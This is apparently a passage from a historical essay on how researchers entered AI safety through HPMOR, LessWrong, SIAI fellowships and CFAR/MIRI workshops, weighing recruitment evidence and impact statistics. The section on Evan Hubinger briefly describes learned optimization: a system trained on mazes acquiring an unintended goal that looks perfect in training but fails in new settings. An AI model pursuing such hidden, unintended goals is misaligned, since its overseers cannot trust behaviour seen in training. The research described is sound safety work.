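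Neel Nanda took longer to enter the field. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 podcast interview, he said he had read HPMOR at 14, the same age as Joseph. He spent a lot of time on LessWrong, and the early arguments about AI safety "just kind of made sense to me", but he did nothing about them for years. He saw alignment as an abstract problem that might become important in a century, and thought the only people working on it were proving useless theorems.

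Nanda studied pure mathematics at Cambridge, interned at two trading firms and planned to go into finance. Near the end of his degree, which he finished in 2020, he noticed that he was avoiding alignment without a good reason. He had never checked what the work involved. He then spent a year interning at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He didn't take to any of the projects, but by the end he believed there was important work to do and he could do some of it.

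Nanda next worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what algorithms a trained neural network has learned. Nanda later led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. On his website, he says that the main goal of his work is to reduce existential risk from AI and that he belongs to both the EA and rationality communities.

Nanda probably read HPMOR six or seven years before he acted on anything he had learned through it, and he had other influences in that time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks*, he said he had got into effective altruism through his university society and, when he was much younger, through reading LessWrong and HPMOR. He said the story has "a very special place in my heart". He didn't say it had been enough by itself, and his plans for a career in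 finance suggest it wasn't.

Evan Hubinger, who studies how AI systems can end up with goals their trainers never intended, belongs with the readers of the blogs rather than with HPMOR's recruits, unless he has credited HPMOR somewhere else. In the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, he named the Sequences, which he read around the end of high school and the start of college. He told The Inside View that his first work in AI safety was an internship at MIRI, which he got because he was good at a style of programming that MIRI was using.

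### What students tell Scott Alexander in private

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and used to be one of LessWrong's most popular authors, believes there are many more cases like these. In a September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he still met bright young MIT students who were working on AI safety. In public they gave a reason involving an adviser, but later, in private, "they admit it was the fanfic", meaning *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

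Alexander is in a good position to hear such things, and he was admitting a mistake. When Yudkowsky began the story, Alexander was among those who gently suggested that it might not be the best use of his time. His report is also plausible, because a graduate student who wants to look serious has good reason to mention an adviser and leave out a Harry Potter story. If many do this, published biographies and interviews will understate HPMOR's influence.

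Nobody can check Alexander's claim, because he gave no names and no number. "Students" could mean three people or thirty. Students who seek out a famous rationalist blogger are also more likely than their classmates to have read rationalist fiction, and they may exaggerate its influence to please him. He was also writing to entertain. In the same passage he estimated that HPMOR had "probably bought Eliezer a few billion dollars in free labor", valuing the researchers at the rates that leading AI companies pay. That figure is valid only if none of them would have entered the field without the story.

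People have made similar guesses about the rationalist community as a whole. *When can Fiction Change the World?*, an essay on how novels influence their readers, estimates that "probably half" of LessWrong users came from among HPMOR's fans. At a CFAR reunion in 2014, some participants tried to think of questions that would divide the group evenly. According to one of them, writing years later, the first that worked was "Are you here because of HPMOR?" This is better evidence than a guess because people answered the question. But they were explaining why they had come to CFAR, and many people who attended its workshops never worked on AI.

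### The 2019 grant for olympiad medalists

If the story had such an effect on people who happened to find it, a donor might hope to repeat that effect by giving copies away. In early 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on behalf of EA donors, recommended $28,000 to give printed copies of HPMOR as prizes to about 650 participants in two contests for high school students, or roughly $43 each. The contests were the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in St. Petersburg. The group EA Russia had oral agreements with the organizers of both to hand out the books. In the same round the fund recommended a grant to Turner for his thesis.

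The fund member who recommended the books divided the case into three questions, including how HPMOR affects its readers and whether olympiad participants are the right readers. The fund member answered the first from personal observation and experience with teaching rationality. Olympiad participants seemed the right readers to the fund member because the contests select for high intelligence and, less strongly, for conscientiousness and creativity, and because teenagers haven't yet chosen a university or a career. The fund member had also attended SPARC summer program events and had found the participants altruistic and eager to improve their thinking. SPARC and a similar European program could also take in anyone the book inspired, while contests in other subjects had no such programs attached.

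The third question was whether the team could carry out the plan. The fund member called this the weakest part of the case, having no prior knowledge of the applicant and having seen no strong endorsement. The fund member was reassured by the belief that the applicant was coordinating with the people behind a successful Russian printing of HPMOR. Mikhail Samin, who had run that printing, later said that this was false and that he first heard of the grant from others. The applicant was also named Mikhail, which probably made the two projects easier to confuse.

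The grant drew a long critique on the EA Forum. The critic accepted that the books might do some good, but saw no evidence that they were the most cost-effective way to interest olympiad participants in the long-term future. The critic argued that the story was free online, and that a shorter book openly about EA or AI would cost less and explain more. The critic also thought that newcomers who gave to the fund might not realize how speculative its grants could be.

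The fund member answered that the aim was to help very talented people think better, and about the long term, not to recruit them into EA, and that trying to persuade high school students to join a movement would be wrong. Because a few exceptional people do a large share of important intellectual work, even a small improvement in their judgment could be very valuable. HPMOR was also a practical choice, since some of the organizers had read it and liked it, and they were not offering to hand out anything else. Another commenter agreed that a book about how to think was a better gift than one that asked readers to join something.

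The reply explains why HPMOR was a more suitable prize than a book of EA arguments, but not why anyone should expect it to change what the winners did. The aim was also less detached than it sounded, since the application offered to add a leaflet from CFAR about EA and rationality. If the goal was better thinking, the fund had no plan to measure it. Both sides could agree that most recipients would read the book for fun or not at all. They disagreed about whether one or two exceptional readers could justify the whole cost, and about how much a grantmaker should trust an intuition that they could.

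The plan for the larger contest then failed. Because of the pandemic, contestants did not travel to St. Petersburg for the 2020 IMO that July and instead took the exam remotely in September. Samin later described the event as canceled and said that the recipients should have returned most of the grant. He had no part in the project, and it is unclear how many books the organizers gave out or how much money was returned.

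Alexander later turned down a proposal to give copies of HPMOR to students in Bangalore, although he thought that "a surprising number" of people joined the rationalist and EA communities through it. He explained that the last attempt had made many people angry about spending charity money on fan fiction, and that he hated it when people were angry at him. He suggested that an investor pay for the books first, and said he might reimburse the investor if evidence then showed that the books had done good.

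### Samin's Russian edition

Samin's own project was much bigger and used no EA money. In July 2018 he started a crowdfunding campaign to print the Russian translation in three volumes. He planned to print 1,000 copies, and reached his goal of about $17,000 within 30 hours. By the end of September about 7,300 people had given about $175,000, which was briefly a record for Russian crowdfunding. He printed 21,000 copies, with a new introduction by Yudkowsky. Because J. K. Rowling's agents had refused to allow a commercial edition, Samin couldn't sell the leftover copies.

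About 11,000 copies went to the campaign's backers. In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, Samin asked LessWrong users how to make the best use of the rest. He had just sent 400 to winners of international and Russian olympiads in mathematics, computer science, biology and other subjects. He had also sent *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on keeping AI under human control, to the about 250 winners who asked for it.

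Samin (2025), in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, reported that by January 2025 he had reached about 1,500 current and former students, more than 60 of them medalists at the IMO or its computer science counterpart. He had their contact details but no time to use them. The only follow-up was an email to those still in high school about the Atlas Fellowship, a program for talented teenagers, and a couple of them became fellows. He wanted a Russian-speaking researcher to go through the list, write to the most promising people about AI risk and offer them a call. He also had 6,000 copies of the book left, after sending more than 2,000 to libraries.

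Unlike the fund member in 2019, Samin said openly that he hoped to find future researchers. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* wrote that this "screams 'cult tactic'" and asked whether the point was to pick out valuable people and get them to serve the community. Samin replied that he wanted capable people to learn about what was probably the most important problem humanity had ever faced, and to be able to work on it if they chose to. This answers the charge of manipulation if the students know why someone is writing to them, but it isn't clear that people who asked for a free novel also wanted to hear about extinction.

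Two olympiad medalists who commented on the EA Forum version disagreed about the plan. One did not think science medalists were an especially useful group, and saw no value in giving the story to people who might become alignment researchers. The other had "partially got into AI safety because of reading HPMOR 10 years ago" and found the plan "extremely reasonable".

Nanda, who was on the British IMO team, is another example. He is the kind of person both projects hoped to find, and he read HPMOR at 14 without being sent a printed copy. Some of Samin's recipients had also read it before they asked for the books. The more popular the story already is among mathematically gifted teenagers, the less difference a free copy can make. In the same discussion, someone, most likely Samin, wrote that "approximately everyone" of Russian origin working on AI safety had got into it because of HPMOR, but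 called this anecdotal. If this is even half true, most of the effect came from the translation and its fame, and much of it may have come before Samin began sending copies to olympiad winners in December 2022.

Samin's LessWrong post of 1 May 2026, *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?*, presents data on the winners' opinions of the story. A TechCrunch writer found HPMOR entertaining but "really tedious". When Turner recommended it as a way into the Sequences, another LessWrong user said that it put many people off.

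Praise for the story does not show that it changed anyone's career. Soares could have praised HPMOR while working as a Google engineer who had forgotten about LessWrong, Turner while a student who laughed at warnings about AI, and Nanda while a teenager heading for a job in finance. The opinions gathered from readers are also likely to favor the story, because Samin sent the books only to people who asked for them, and those who loved it were probably more willing to tell him what they thought.

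To learn whether the books changed careers, someone would have to ask the same people in five or ten years what they work on and how they came to it. Even then, recipients who had also asked for *Human Compatible* might have become researchers because of Russell. Comparing recipients with olympiad winners who never requested a copy would be unfair, because those winners were probably less interested to begin with. The best comparison would be with people who wanted the books and didn't get them, but Samin had thousands of copies to spare and no reason to turn anyone away.

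## What did meetups and visiting fellowships add to reading?

In March 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, a LessWrong writer living in Los Angeles, published a post advising the Singularity Institute on how to get its work into mainstream cognitive science journals. He assumed he wasn't special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow, until Louie Helm, an Institute volunteer, called him on Skype and talked him into it. Muehlhauser moved to the Bay Area in April, and by November he was the Institute's executive director.

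He told this story a few weeks later in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, saying he had become executive director within nine months of first contact, which fits the dates in Timelines. By his account, he was very interested in rationality before he found LessWrong. When he came across the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, one of his first thoughts was that rationality mattered much more than he had supposed. So he probably already believed the problem was real and needed Helm only to persuade him that he might be useful.

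Other readers shared Muehlhauser's doubt. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon wrote that it had kept more than one brilliant person from getting in touch. Salamon advised such people to let the Institute be the one to say no, and Muehlhauser repeated this advice almost word for word in his video.

The Institute's own writing was partly to blame. Around 2002 Yudkowsky had written a guide for would-be AI programmers warning that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, and several people who commented on Salamon's call said the guide had put them off. One had concluded that the Institute had a use only for donors and programmers, but had since been given the impression that they might be of some use, and had applied that day. Yudkowsky agreed that the guide needed updating, and wrote that Salamon and her colleagues could work with a much wider range of people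 than he could.

### What the Institute could learn from a visitor

One of Muehlhauser's first projects as an intern was to write the Institute's first strategic plan. He spent more than a hundred hours on it and worked with everyone in the organization. The Institute hired him as a researcher at the end of the summer. When Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, gave up his salary to start a medical company, the Institute needed someone to run it, and Muehlhauser said he was "the favorite choice". His colleagues already knew how he worked. They could have learned from his posts that he read widely and wrote clearly, but they had to work with him to learn whether he could get a whole staff to agree on a plan.

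The Institute was small enough to need a trial like this, and running one was cheap. GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky interviewed its staff in February 2011, and his published notes (Karnofsky 2011) list four full-time employees. The whole fellows program cost about $15,000 a month. The staff told him it had mostly been a way to have interesting people around for a few months, and that it had almost paid for itself in donations. Those donations evidently came from some of the visitors or people they knew.

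Muehlhauser called himself both an intern and a former visiting fellow, though the existing version of the fellows program was due to end in March 2011, just before he arrived. Whichever title was right, the chance to work unpaid alongside the staff helped him. Helm and Carl Shulman, whom the Institute hired at about the same time, had also volunteered there first.

A LessWrong user asked whether it would look bad to have a recent intern in charge. Muehlhauser answered that the Institute did not expect people to "pay [their] dues" and put them wherever they could do the most good. He had just benefited from this policy and was using the same video to ask for more researchers, so he was not a neutral witness. A less flattering explanation is that the Institute had very few people to choose from. Both explanations are probably true, and both suggest that someone who arrived in 2011 could rise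 faster than in a larger field.

He stayed in charge until 2015, when Soares succeeded him. Timelines credits his years there with better relations with donors and AI researchers, and with the shift from outreach to research. He later funded work on AI governance, the rules and institutions that control how people build and use AI.

The visit also changed his mind about the advice he had given in March. Soon after he arrived, he wrote a second post explaining why the Institute should not put much effort into journals. He argued that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts than read the journals, and that much of the work of publishing a paper comes after its main ideas are finished. Journals also took four months to two years to publish a paper, and their reviewers disliked ideas that sounded weird.

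Muehlhauser might never have heard these reasonable arguments in Los Angeles. But he was living among people who had mostly done without journals, and he hoped to work for them. Karnofsky, who was not seeking a job there, had told the staff that February that he saw few impressive achievements, such as publications or patents, to help him judge whether they were the right team. They had replied that they were pushing to publish in academic journals. Personal contact gave Muehlhauser better information about the Institute but made him a less independent critic.

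Outsiders also used conversation to judge the Institute. Its staff told Karnofsky that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to their ideas, found none, and became a donor. This account comes from the Institute, which had good reason to tell a potential supporter about a wealthy donor who had tested its ideas carefully. Tallinn's support is documented, though. From December 2010 to January 2011, he and Edwin Evans matched donations to the Institute up to a total of $125,000.

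Tallinn could find plenty of rebuttals online, but in person he could press people on their objections and see which ones they would still defend. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might change his own mind, and the two corresponded that May and June. According to Timelines, Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, was on their first call. This shows that Amodei was hearing arguments about the Institute's work by 2011, but not how he first came across them. A year later Karnofsky still declined to recommend the Institute.

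### What the visitors did there

One of the fullest testimonials under *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* came from a software developer in Sweden who spent five weeks of vacation at the house in the summer of 2009. The developer had worried about not being talented enough to contribute, but worked on the website for the Institute's annual conference and on a tool that let people assign probabilities to future events and see what those probabilities implied. They also worked on papers with Shulman and another researcher, Nick Tarleton, read a great deal, and argued about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

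The developer's biggest regret was having "kept lurking for so long" before getting in touch. By December they were back at the house and seemed to have found a programming job in the Bay Area. They planned to donate some of the salary, and living nearby would make it easier to help with projects. The fellowship had led them to move to another continent to support the cause, though not as a researcher.

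Another participant, who had also doubted whether they could contribute, came as an intern that summer and returned as a volunteer, mostly to write academic papers. They found talking with people immersed in the subject more educational and motivating than "following things through the internet". Someone who had attended the same summer made a similar point in 2010, under *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, saying they had come away understanding what was going on in the field "rather than just guessing".

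Some of the help was simple. In the spring of 2010, Yudkowsky was struggling to turn his essays into a book. He had written the essays quickly, with readers commenting as he went, but the book was going slowly without that feedback. He asked people at the fellows' house to watch him write, and then invited one of them, Kaj Sotala, to his home. With Sotala there, he wrote more words of the book in a day than he ever had before. Sotala went back two days later and agreed to come twice more the following week.

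All these accounts are favorable, and most appeared under advertisements for the program. At least two of the writers were staying at the house when they posted. Visitors who had a bad time would have had little reason to comment, and might not have wanted to in front of the hosts. The testimonials are good evidence of what people did there, but not of how many benefited.

The program also favored people who had the time and money to go. One commenter on the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* said a month without salary would be difficult to manage, and another didn't expect to have enough free time until a year and a half later. Students and well-paid programmers could spare the time or money more easily than most. If the visitors went on to do more than other readers, this may be partly because they were already freer to change their lives.

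People did not always have to meet before they could work together. In the same discussion, Wei Dai, an independent thinker, said that for years he had found few people to discuss decision theory with, but that it had become a fairly popular topic because people connected it with existential risk. Muehlhauser explained that Yudkowsky had posted some open problems in decision theory on the blog and readers had proposed solutions, which led to a workshop and a mailing list. This worked because a good answer to a well-defined puzzle is impressive whoever posts it. Finding someone to write a strategic plan this way would have been much harder.

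### Katja Grace's change of cause

Katja Grace changed causes after meeting people who disagreed with her priorities. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she said that more than ten years earlier she had been trying to do whatever seemed most important. She thought this was aid to poor countries, or perhaps sustainability, because as an undergraduate she had got the impression that the world would end if things were unsustainable. Then she "ran into AI Risk people", who told her to worry about AI instead.

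She already wanted to prevent disasters, so they only had to convince her that she was worried about the wrong one. Her wording suggests they talked in person, though she could have met them online. She was looking back over a decade and told the story in a few sentences, so the order of events is more reliable than the details.

The Lifeboat Foundation's biography *Katja Grace* describes her as a past visiting fellow of both the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. It doesn't date the visits, but it was written while she was still a student at the Australian National University, so both came early in her career. It also mentions her work on the "Great Filter", the idea that some step between lifeless matter and a civilization spreading through space must be extremely unlikely, since we see no such civilizations. She argued that several common ways of reasoning about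 our own existence imply that more of the filter lies ahead of us than we would otherwise think, which would make humanity's chances worse than they look.

It is unclear whether she wrote this before or after her visits. If she wrote it before, the fellowships brought in someone who was already doing related research. Either way, the biography is good evidence that she visited, but not that visiting persuaded her.

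Her later work is better documented. By January 2015 she was writing for AI Impacts, a project she co-founded to study when advanced AI might arrive and what might happen when it does. Much of the project's work is historical. To judge whether AI is likely to improve in a sudden jump, it looks at whether earlier technologies did. That February, Grace (2015) asked whether penicillin had been a break with earlier progress or an excellent discovery only slightly better than the one before it. She later asked a similar question about the cotton gin.

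Both organizations that had hosted Katja Grace later supported AI Impacts. In July 2015 she announced two grants, including $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute to keep the work going until September (Grace, 2015). The Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI, made her a research associate. Kumar (2016) gave that as her position in *AI Researcher Katja Grace* and listed a recommended grant of $49,310 for AI Impacts. In 2023 Grace said the project was still at MIRI, although "pretty separate" from it.

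The visits may well have made this support easier to get. A new project on an unusual subject has few results, so a funder has to rely heavily on what it knows about the person running it. But by 2015 both organizations could also have judged Grace by her writing, and no record shows how much the visits mattered. Her case is weaker evidence than Muehlhauser's that staying with an organization led to a position there.

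Grace also kept more distance from the people who had recruited her. She told Hear This Idea that she had been trying for ages to set out the arguments for AI risk precisely and work out whether they were any good. She published a long list of counterarguments, including the possibility that very capable AI systems won't pursue goals single-mindedly or will learn human values fairly well from examples. The people she met had convinced her that the question was worth years of work, but not that their answer was right.

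Grace was still working on AI risk in May 2026, when she published *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (Grace, 2026), which recommended a podcast based on her own case for the danger. This was at least thirteen years after her first contact, so she is a lasting contributor.

### What meetups could and couldn't do

There is much less evidence about what meetups added. In *Call for Volunteers*, Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows program, sought people to teach the fellows unusual skills, including yoga and the Alexander technique, a method of improving posture and movement. He mentioned regular LessWrong meetups in New York, Boston and Los Angeles, and suggested that readers elsewhere post their skills too, in case a meetup group was interested. Someone could attend such a group for self-improvement and company without thinking much about AI.

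Muehlhauser lived in one of those three cities, but he said Helm's call got him to apply, so living near a meetup is poor evidence that someone entered the field through it.

*Berkeley visit report*, probably written in 2012 or soon after, describes a trip that the organizer of a LessWrong group in Fort Collins, Colorado, took with a friend from the group. The organizer wanted to get to know people associated with LessWrong, the Singularity Institute and CFAR. Shannon, a woman in Berkeley who liked introducing people with shared interests, offered a spare room and held a video call to plan the trip.

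This meetup kept up the interest of people who already thought the community was worth their time. It gave the organizer a companion for the trip, and perhaps a reason to go, but the organizer was committed enough to run a group before ever visiting Berkeley. Nothing in the account of the trip suggests that either traveler changed careers, so it would be a mistake to count them as people a meetup recruited into AI safety.

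A meetup group in Colorado also had less to offer than the house in Santa Clara. Its members could spend an evening arguing about an essay, but they had no research positions to give and would rarely have seen one another do a month's work. Outside Berkeley, a meetup could keep someone interested until they applied for a fellowship or workshop, but that person would later be more likely to mention the fellowship than the meetup.

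Meetups also left fewer records than fellowships. A fellow had to apply, stayed for weeks and could mention the visit in a biography, as Grace's shows. Someone who gradually came to take AI risk seriously while going to a café meetup every other Sunday had filed no application and couldn't date the change to a particular day.

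## Who came through workshops and summer programs?

Workshops are better documented than meetups. CFAR and MIRI chose whom to admit and later tried to find out what their participants had gone on to do, partly to inform donors. But their programs were meant for different kinds of people, and the published figures often combine the programs.

### Whom each program wanted

CFAR's general workshops lasted about five days and took people who wanted to reason better, whatever they meant to use it for. Participants practiced techniques such as goal factoring (listing the goals behind a plan and looking for better ways to reach each one) and double crux (in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change one of their minds). In its 2017 impact report, CFAR counted 894 alumni as of June. The total includes people from specialized programs as well as general workshops,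 and about one program in nine had focused on AI safety.

MIRI's small research workshops were for people who could already do the mathematics. According to Timelines, MIRI held four between November 2012 and September 2013. Three lasted about a week, and the one in April 2013 lasted three weeks. At least two participants, Soares and the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, later got jobs at MIRI. There seems to be no published count of how many participants did.

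Enthusiasts elsewhere ran local versions called MIRIx workshops. In *MIRIxUW workshop report*, Sam Eisenstat (2015) told a LessWrong mailing list that four people had met for a day at the University of Waterloo to discuss writing by Christiano and others on logic and probability. Eisenstat later worked at Google and then joined MIRI, according to MIRI's team page. He had announced the workshop and picked the reading, so he was clearly interested before it took place.

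SPARC took mathematically talented high school students and college freshmen. In 2019 its classes covered double crux, improv games and "statistical street fighting", according to CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019). Two of that year's instructors were former students. CFAR's figures don't show how many SPARC students went into AI safety. The 2017 report has a category of 13 people who had worked with CFAR, SPARC or a similar European camp, but teaching at a camp is not AI safety work. SPARC's first students were still in their early twenties in 2017, so a count then would have been too early.

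MIRI and CFAR jointly ran a summer fellows program for mathematicians and programmers with "a serious interest" in technical progress on alignment, according to CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019). The program lasted three weeks in 2015 and about two in 2019, when 31 people attended. Applications rose from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), so the acceptance rate fell from 40% to less than 18%.

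In February 2018 the two organizations added AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of all-expenses-paid workshops lasting four or five days, mainly for programmers, including some with no previous interest in AI safety. About half of the material was on reasoning and half on alignment. A MIRI staff member explained on GreaterWrong that the summer program put more weight on mathematics and AIRCS more on computer science. MIRI held eight AIRCS workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019, with about 15 participants in each. By 2023 it had no plans for more, according to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*.

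### From 894 alumni to a few recruits

CFAR surveyed its alumni in May 2016 and June 2017, asking whether contact with CFAR had increased the good they did and what they now did differently. Its staff read the answers and counted someone as having an "increase in expected impact" if the person's new path looked valuable and substantially better than the old one, and CFAR had played a significant part in the change. They counted 159 such people, almost 18% of alumni.

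That figure is much higher than the share who entered AI safety. The largest group was 32 donors, and giving an extra $5,000 to effective charities was enough to qualify. The share shrinks as the definition gets closer to AI safety work:

| Who counts | People | Share of 894 alumni |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with an increase in expected impact | 159 | 17.8% |
| People at EA or AI organizations, at or with MIRI, or preparing for a technical career in AI safety | 62 | 6.9% |
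| People at or with MIRI, or preparing for a technical career in AI safety | 43 | 4.8% |
| People who had worked at or with MIRI | 15 | 1.7% |

The second row is too broad, because it includes staff of organizations such as GiveWell as well as DeepMind and OpenAI. The third leaves out the people at DeepMind and OpenAI but includes 28 people who didn't yet have a job in the field. About half the alumni didn't answer the survey, and counting only those who did doubles the MIRI share to about 3.4%. But CFAR worked closely with MIRI and would have known about most of its staff and collaborators anyway, so 1.7% is probably more accurate.

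Some of those 15 people would have worked with MIRI even if CFAR had never existed. For case studies published in January 2017, CFAR (2017) asked several of them to guess how likely they were to have done so. Jessica Taylor was planning to do machine learning research at Google when she attended a workshop in January 2015. She spent much of the workshop thinking about her career and joined MIRI that August. She guessed that there was a 10% to 50% chance she would never have joined without CFAR. LaVictoire, who was choosing between academia and data science when he attended a 2012 workshop, thought CFAR had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%. If he was right, then given that he did join, there was about a 50% chance that he would not have done so without CFAR.

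If the same range of 10% to 50% applied to all 15, CFAR would have added between about two and eight people to MIRI's work, or one for every 120 to 600 alumni. This estimate is rough because it relies on guesses by two people whom CFAR chose to profile, and it ignores people who would have joined anyway, but later. The workshops could still have been worthwhile at the lowest figure, because MIRI had only six research fellows at the start of 2017, and Soares thought that if one of them hadn't joined, the team would simply have been smaller.

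AIRCS did better by this measure, as expected of a program designed for recruiting. By December 2019, MIRI had hired six of its graduates, and 12 graduates, including those six, had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, according to CFAR (2019). The program had run sixteen workshops of about 15 people, or about 240 places, so about 2.5% of places led to a job at MIRI and 5% to a technical job or internship in the field. The rates per person are slightly higher, because at least one workshop was for people who had already attended. MIRI (2018) announced that Ben Weinstein-Raun, a software engineer at the self-driving car company Cruise, had joined its research staff after attending one of these workshops, which was for potential hires with strong engineering backgrounds.

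### Scott Garrabrant was already working for MIRI

Scott Garrabrant was a doctoral student in mathematics at UCLA. His first LessWrong post, in June 2013, came from an interest in logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. According to Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* (2018), he described his solution to Abram Demski that December, thinking Demski was "just a smart person" at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the same problem, and had a better solution.

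In April 2014 the two started the first MIRIx group. Garrabrant still hadn't contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop, "because I was dumb", as he put it. They visited MIRI that August and talked with Soares, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Fallenstein.

Soon afterward, Garrabrant set his group a test based on Benford's law, the pattern that in many sequences of large numbers, the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time. If a number in such a sequence is far too large for anyone to calculate its first digit, a good method should learn to give a probability of about 30% to the statement that it starts with 1. In March 2015, he found a clumsy method that passed. He asked Muehlhauser for a summer job so that he could write it up, but became a MIRI contractor instead.

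He attended his first MIRI workshop in May and the summer fellows program in July, and began working for MIRI full time in December. The following February, while walking to work, he saw how to solve the larger problem. He could treat the probabilities as prices in a betting market and require that no gambler with limited money could win an unlimited amount by trading at those prices. Probabilities that meet this condition pass his test and converge over time. This idea became logical induction, which Soares considered MIRI's most important research result in five years.

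The summer program helped Garrabrant decide on a career, though he already knew about MIRI and the problems it worked on. He told CFAR that, with a year of graduate school left, he had been choosing between MIRI and a research post in combinatorics. Being around people who were excited about MIRI led him to commit to it, and he then finished his PhD in five months. He guessed that without the program he would most likely have joined MIRI half a year later, though he might have taken the other post.

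CFAR's case study mentions that he had already made progress on MIRI's problems, but leaves out that he had been a MIRI contractor for about four months before the program began. This omission makes the program look more important than it was. The meetup where he found Demski probably mattered at least as much as the program, and is one of the few meetups whose contribution is documented. His history is about the mathematics, so it doesn't show when he came to think that AI was dangerous.

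### Evan Hubinger went from intern to fellow

Hubinger came to AI safety through effective altruism (EA) as well as the Sequences. About halfway through his degree at Harvey Mudd College, he began running its EA club, and he told the Future of Life Institute that this made him look into which causes to spend his career on. At the EA Global conference, he met people from MIRI, who invited him to do a programming internship.

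He attended the summer fellows program while he was an intern. MIRI sent all six of that summer's interns to the program, so he probably didn't have to compete for a place. The year was almost certainly 2018. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's record of a workshop that August (CHAI, 2018) lists him among the participants from MIRI.

At the program, Hubinger heard people discussing "optimization daemons", an early name for the problem of unintended goals. For example, a system trained to reach the end of a maze might learn to look for something that happened to be at the end of every training maze. It would do perfectly in training and then go to the wrong place in a new maze. Hubinger and some of the other participants worked on this problem, which led to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper he wrote with four co-authors, including Garrabrant.

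The paper gave Hubinger the chance to work with Christiano, who invited him to apply for an internship at OpenAI. He went there after graduating, then returned to MIRI as research staff. By then he had learned about the rationalist community by reading, met his future employer at an EA conference and found his research subject at a summer program. He didn't say when he became convinced AI risk was important, but he had taken the internship before he became a fellow.

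MIRI (2019) announced Hubinger's hiring in an appeal for donations, and said a few lines later that it typically found new staff through AIRCS. Hubinger didn't mention AIRCS when he described his route, though the appeal could easily give readers the impression that he came through it.

### Victoria Krakovna met her friends at a workshop

The case that the general workshops changed someone's mind is stronger for Victoria Krakovna, who joined DeepMind's safety team. According to CFAR's case study, she had read some rationalist writing online but had given little thought to AI safety before she attended the trial workshop in the summer of 2011. That fall she moved to Boston for a PhD and looked up people she had met at the workshop. Conversations with them and others in the local community led her to take AI risk more seriously.

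In 2013 Krakovna and several other Boston rationalists started a group house called Citadel. The physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn visited that fall, and in March 2014 Krakovna, Tegmark, Tallinn and two others founded the Future of Life Institute. Krakovna coordinated the institute's volunteers, many of whom worked from Citadel on its first AI safety conference, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. She met the leaders of DeepMind at the conference, which eventually led to her job there.

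Krakovna thought she would have been less likely to get deeply involved in the Boston community without the people she knew through CFAR, and less likely to work on AI safety without that community. At the workshop she made friends who lived in the city she was about to move to, and they did much to persuade her over the next two years. Her account was part of CFAR's effort to demonstrate its impact, and she gave it more than five years after the workshop. But she describes a specific sequence of events, and several of them, such as the founding of the institute, are easy to check.

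### How much credit the organizers could take

CFAR's own figures suggest that its workshops rarely introduced people to AI risk. In summer 2017, it requested interviews with 29 of its highest-impact alumni and completed profiles of 22. Twelve of the 22 worked directly on AI safety. All 12 knew about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. CFAR's staff had also recognized most of the 22 as promising when they arrived. Among alumni in general, 32% of those already involved in EA or the rationalist community increased their impact, compared with 14% of the others.

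In December 2019 CFAR reported that 38 of the 66 technical alignment researchers at five leading groups (58%) had attended some kind of workshop. Some may have attended after entering the field, since people who already work in a small field tend to go to its events. CFAR claimed a "non-trivial causal role" in at least 15 of the 66 careers (23%).

Organizers also claimed credit for the same people. According to CFAR's case studies, Fallenstein had already done research with MIRI but hesitated to leave a PhD program for a job there. After a July 2013 workshop, a conversation with a CFAR staff member helped Fallenstein see that the drawbacks were fixable. After Soares's December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein asked about him, which led MIRI to hire him. Soares thought it would otherwise have taken him at least a couple of years longer to get involved. CFAR could therefore claim some credit for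 his hiring too. CFAR also points out that four of the Future of Life Institute's five founders were its alumni. One of them, Tallinn, attended in March 2013, more than two years after he began matching donations to the Singularity Institute.

CFAR ran into this problem when it compared its AI-focused programs with its general workshops. The AI programs came out 3.7 times as effective per participant when every program a person attended got full credit for that person's impact, and 2.9 times when only the first program got credit. Neither calculation corrects for AI programs attracting people who already cared about AI, and CFAR warned that the factors that predicted impact didn't necessarily cause it.

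CFAR's claims about the workshops' influence also varied with the wording. In August 2019, CFAR said that eight AIRCS alumni had found new full-time jobs in AI safety, and that roughly half of them credited the workshops with a substantial role. That December, in a post asking for donations, CFAR counted 12 people who had taken jobs or internships and judged that AIRCS had played a "non-trivial" role for nine of them. The share rose from about half to three quarters, but the second count included internships and used a much easier standard. Three of the 12 had already left those positions.

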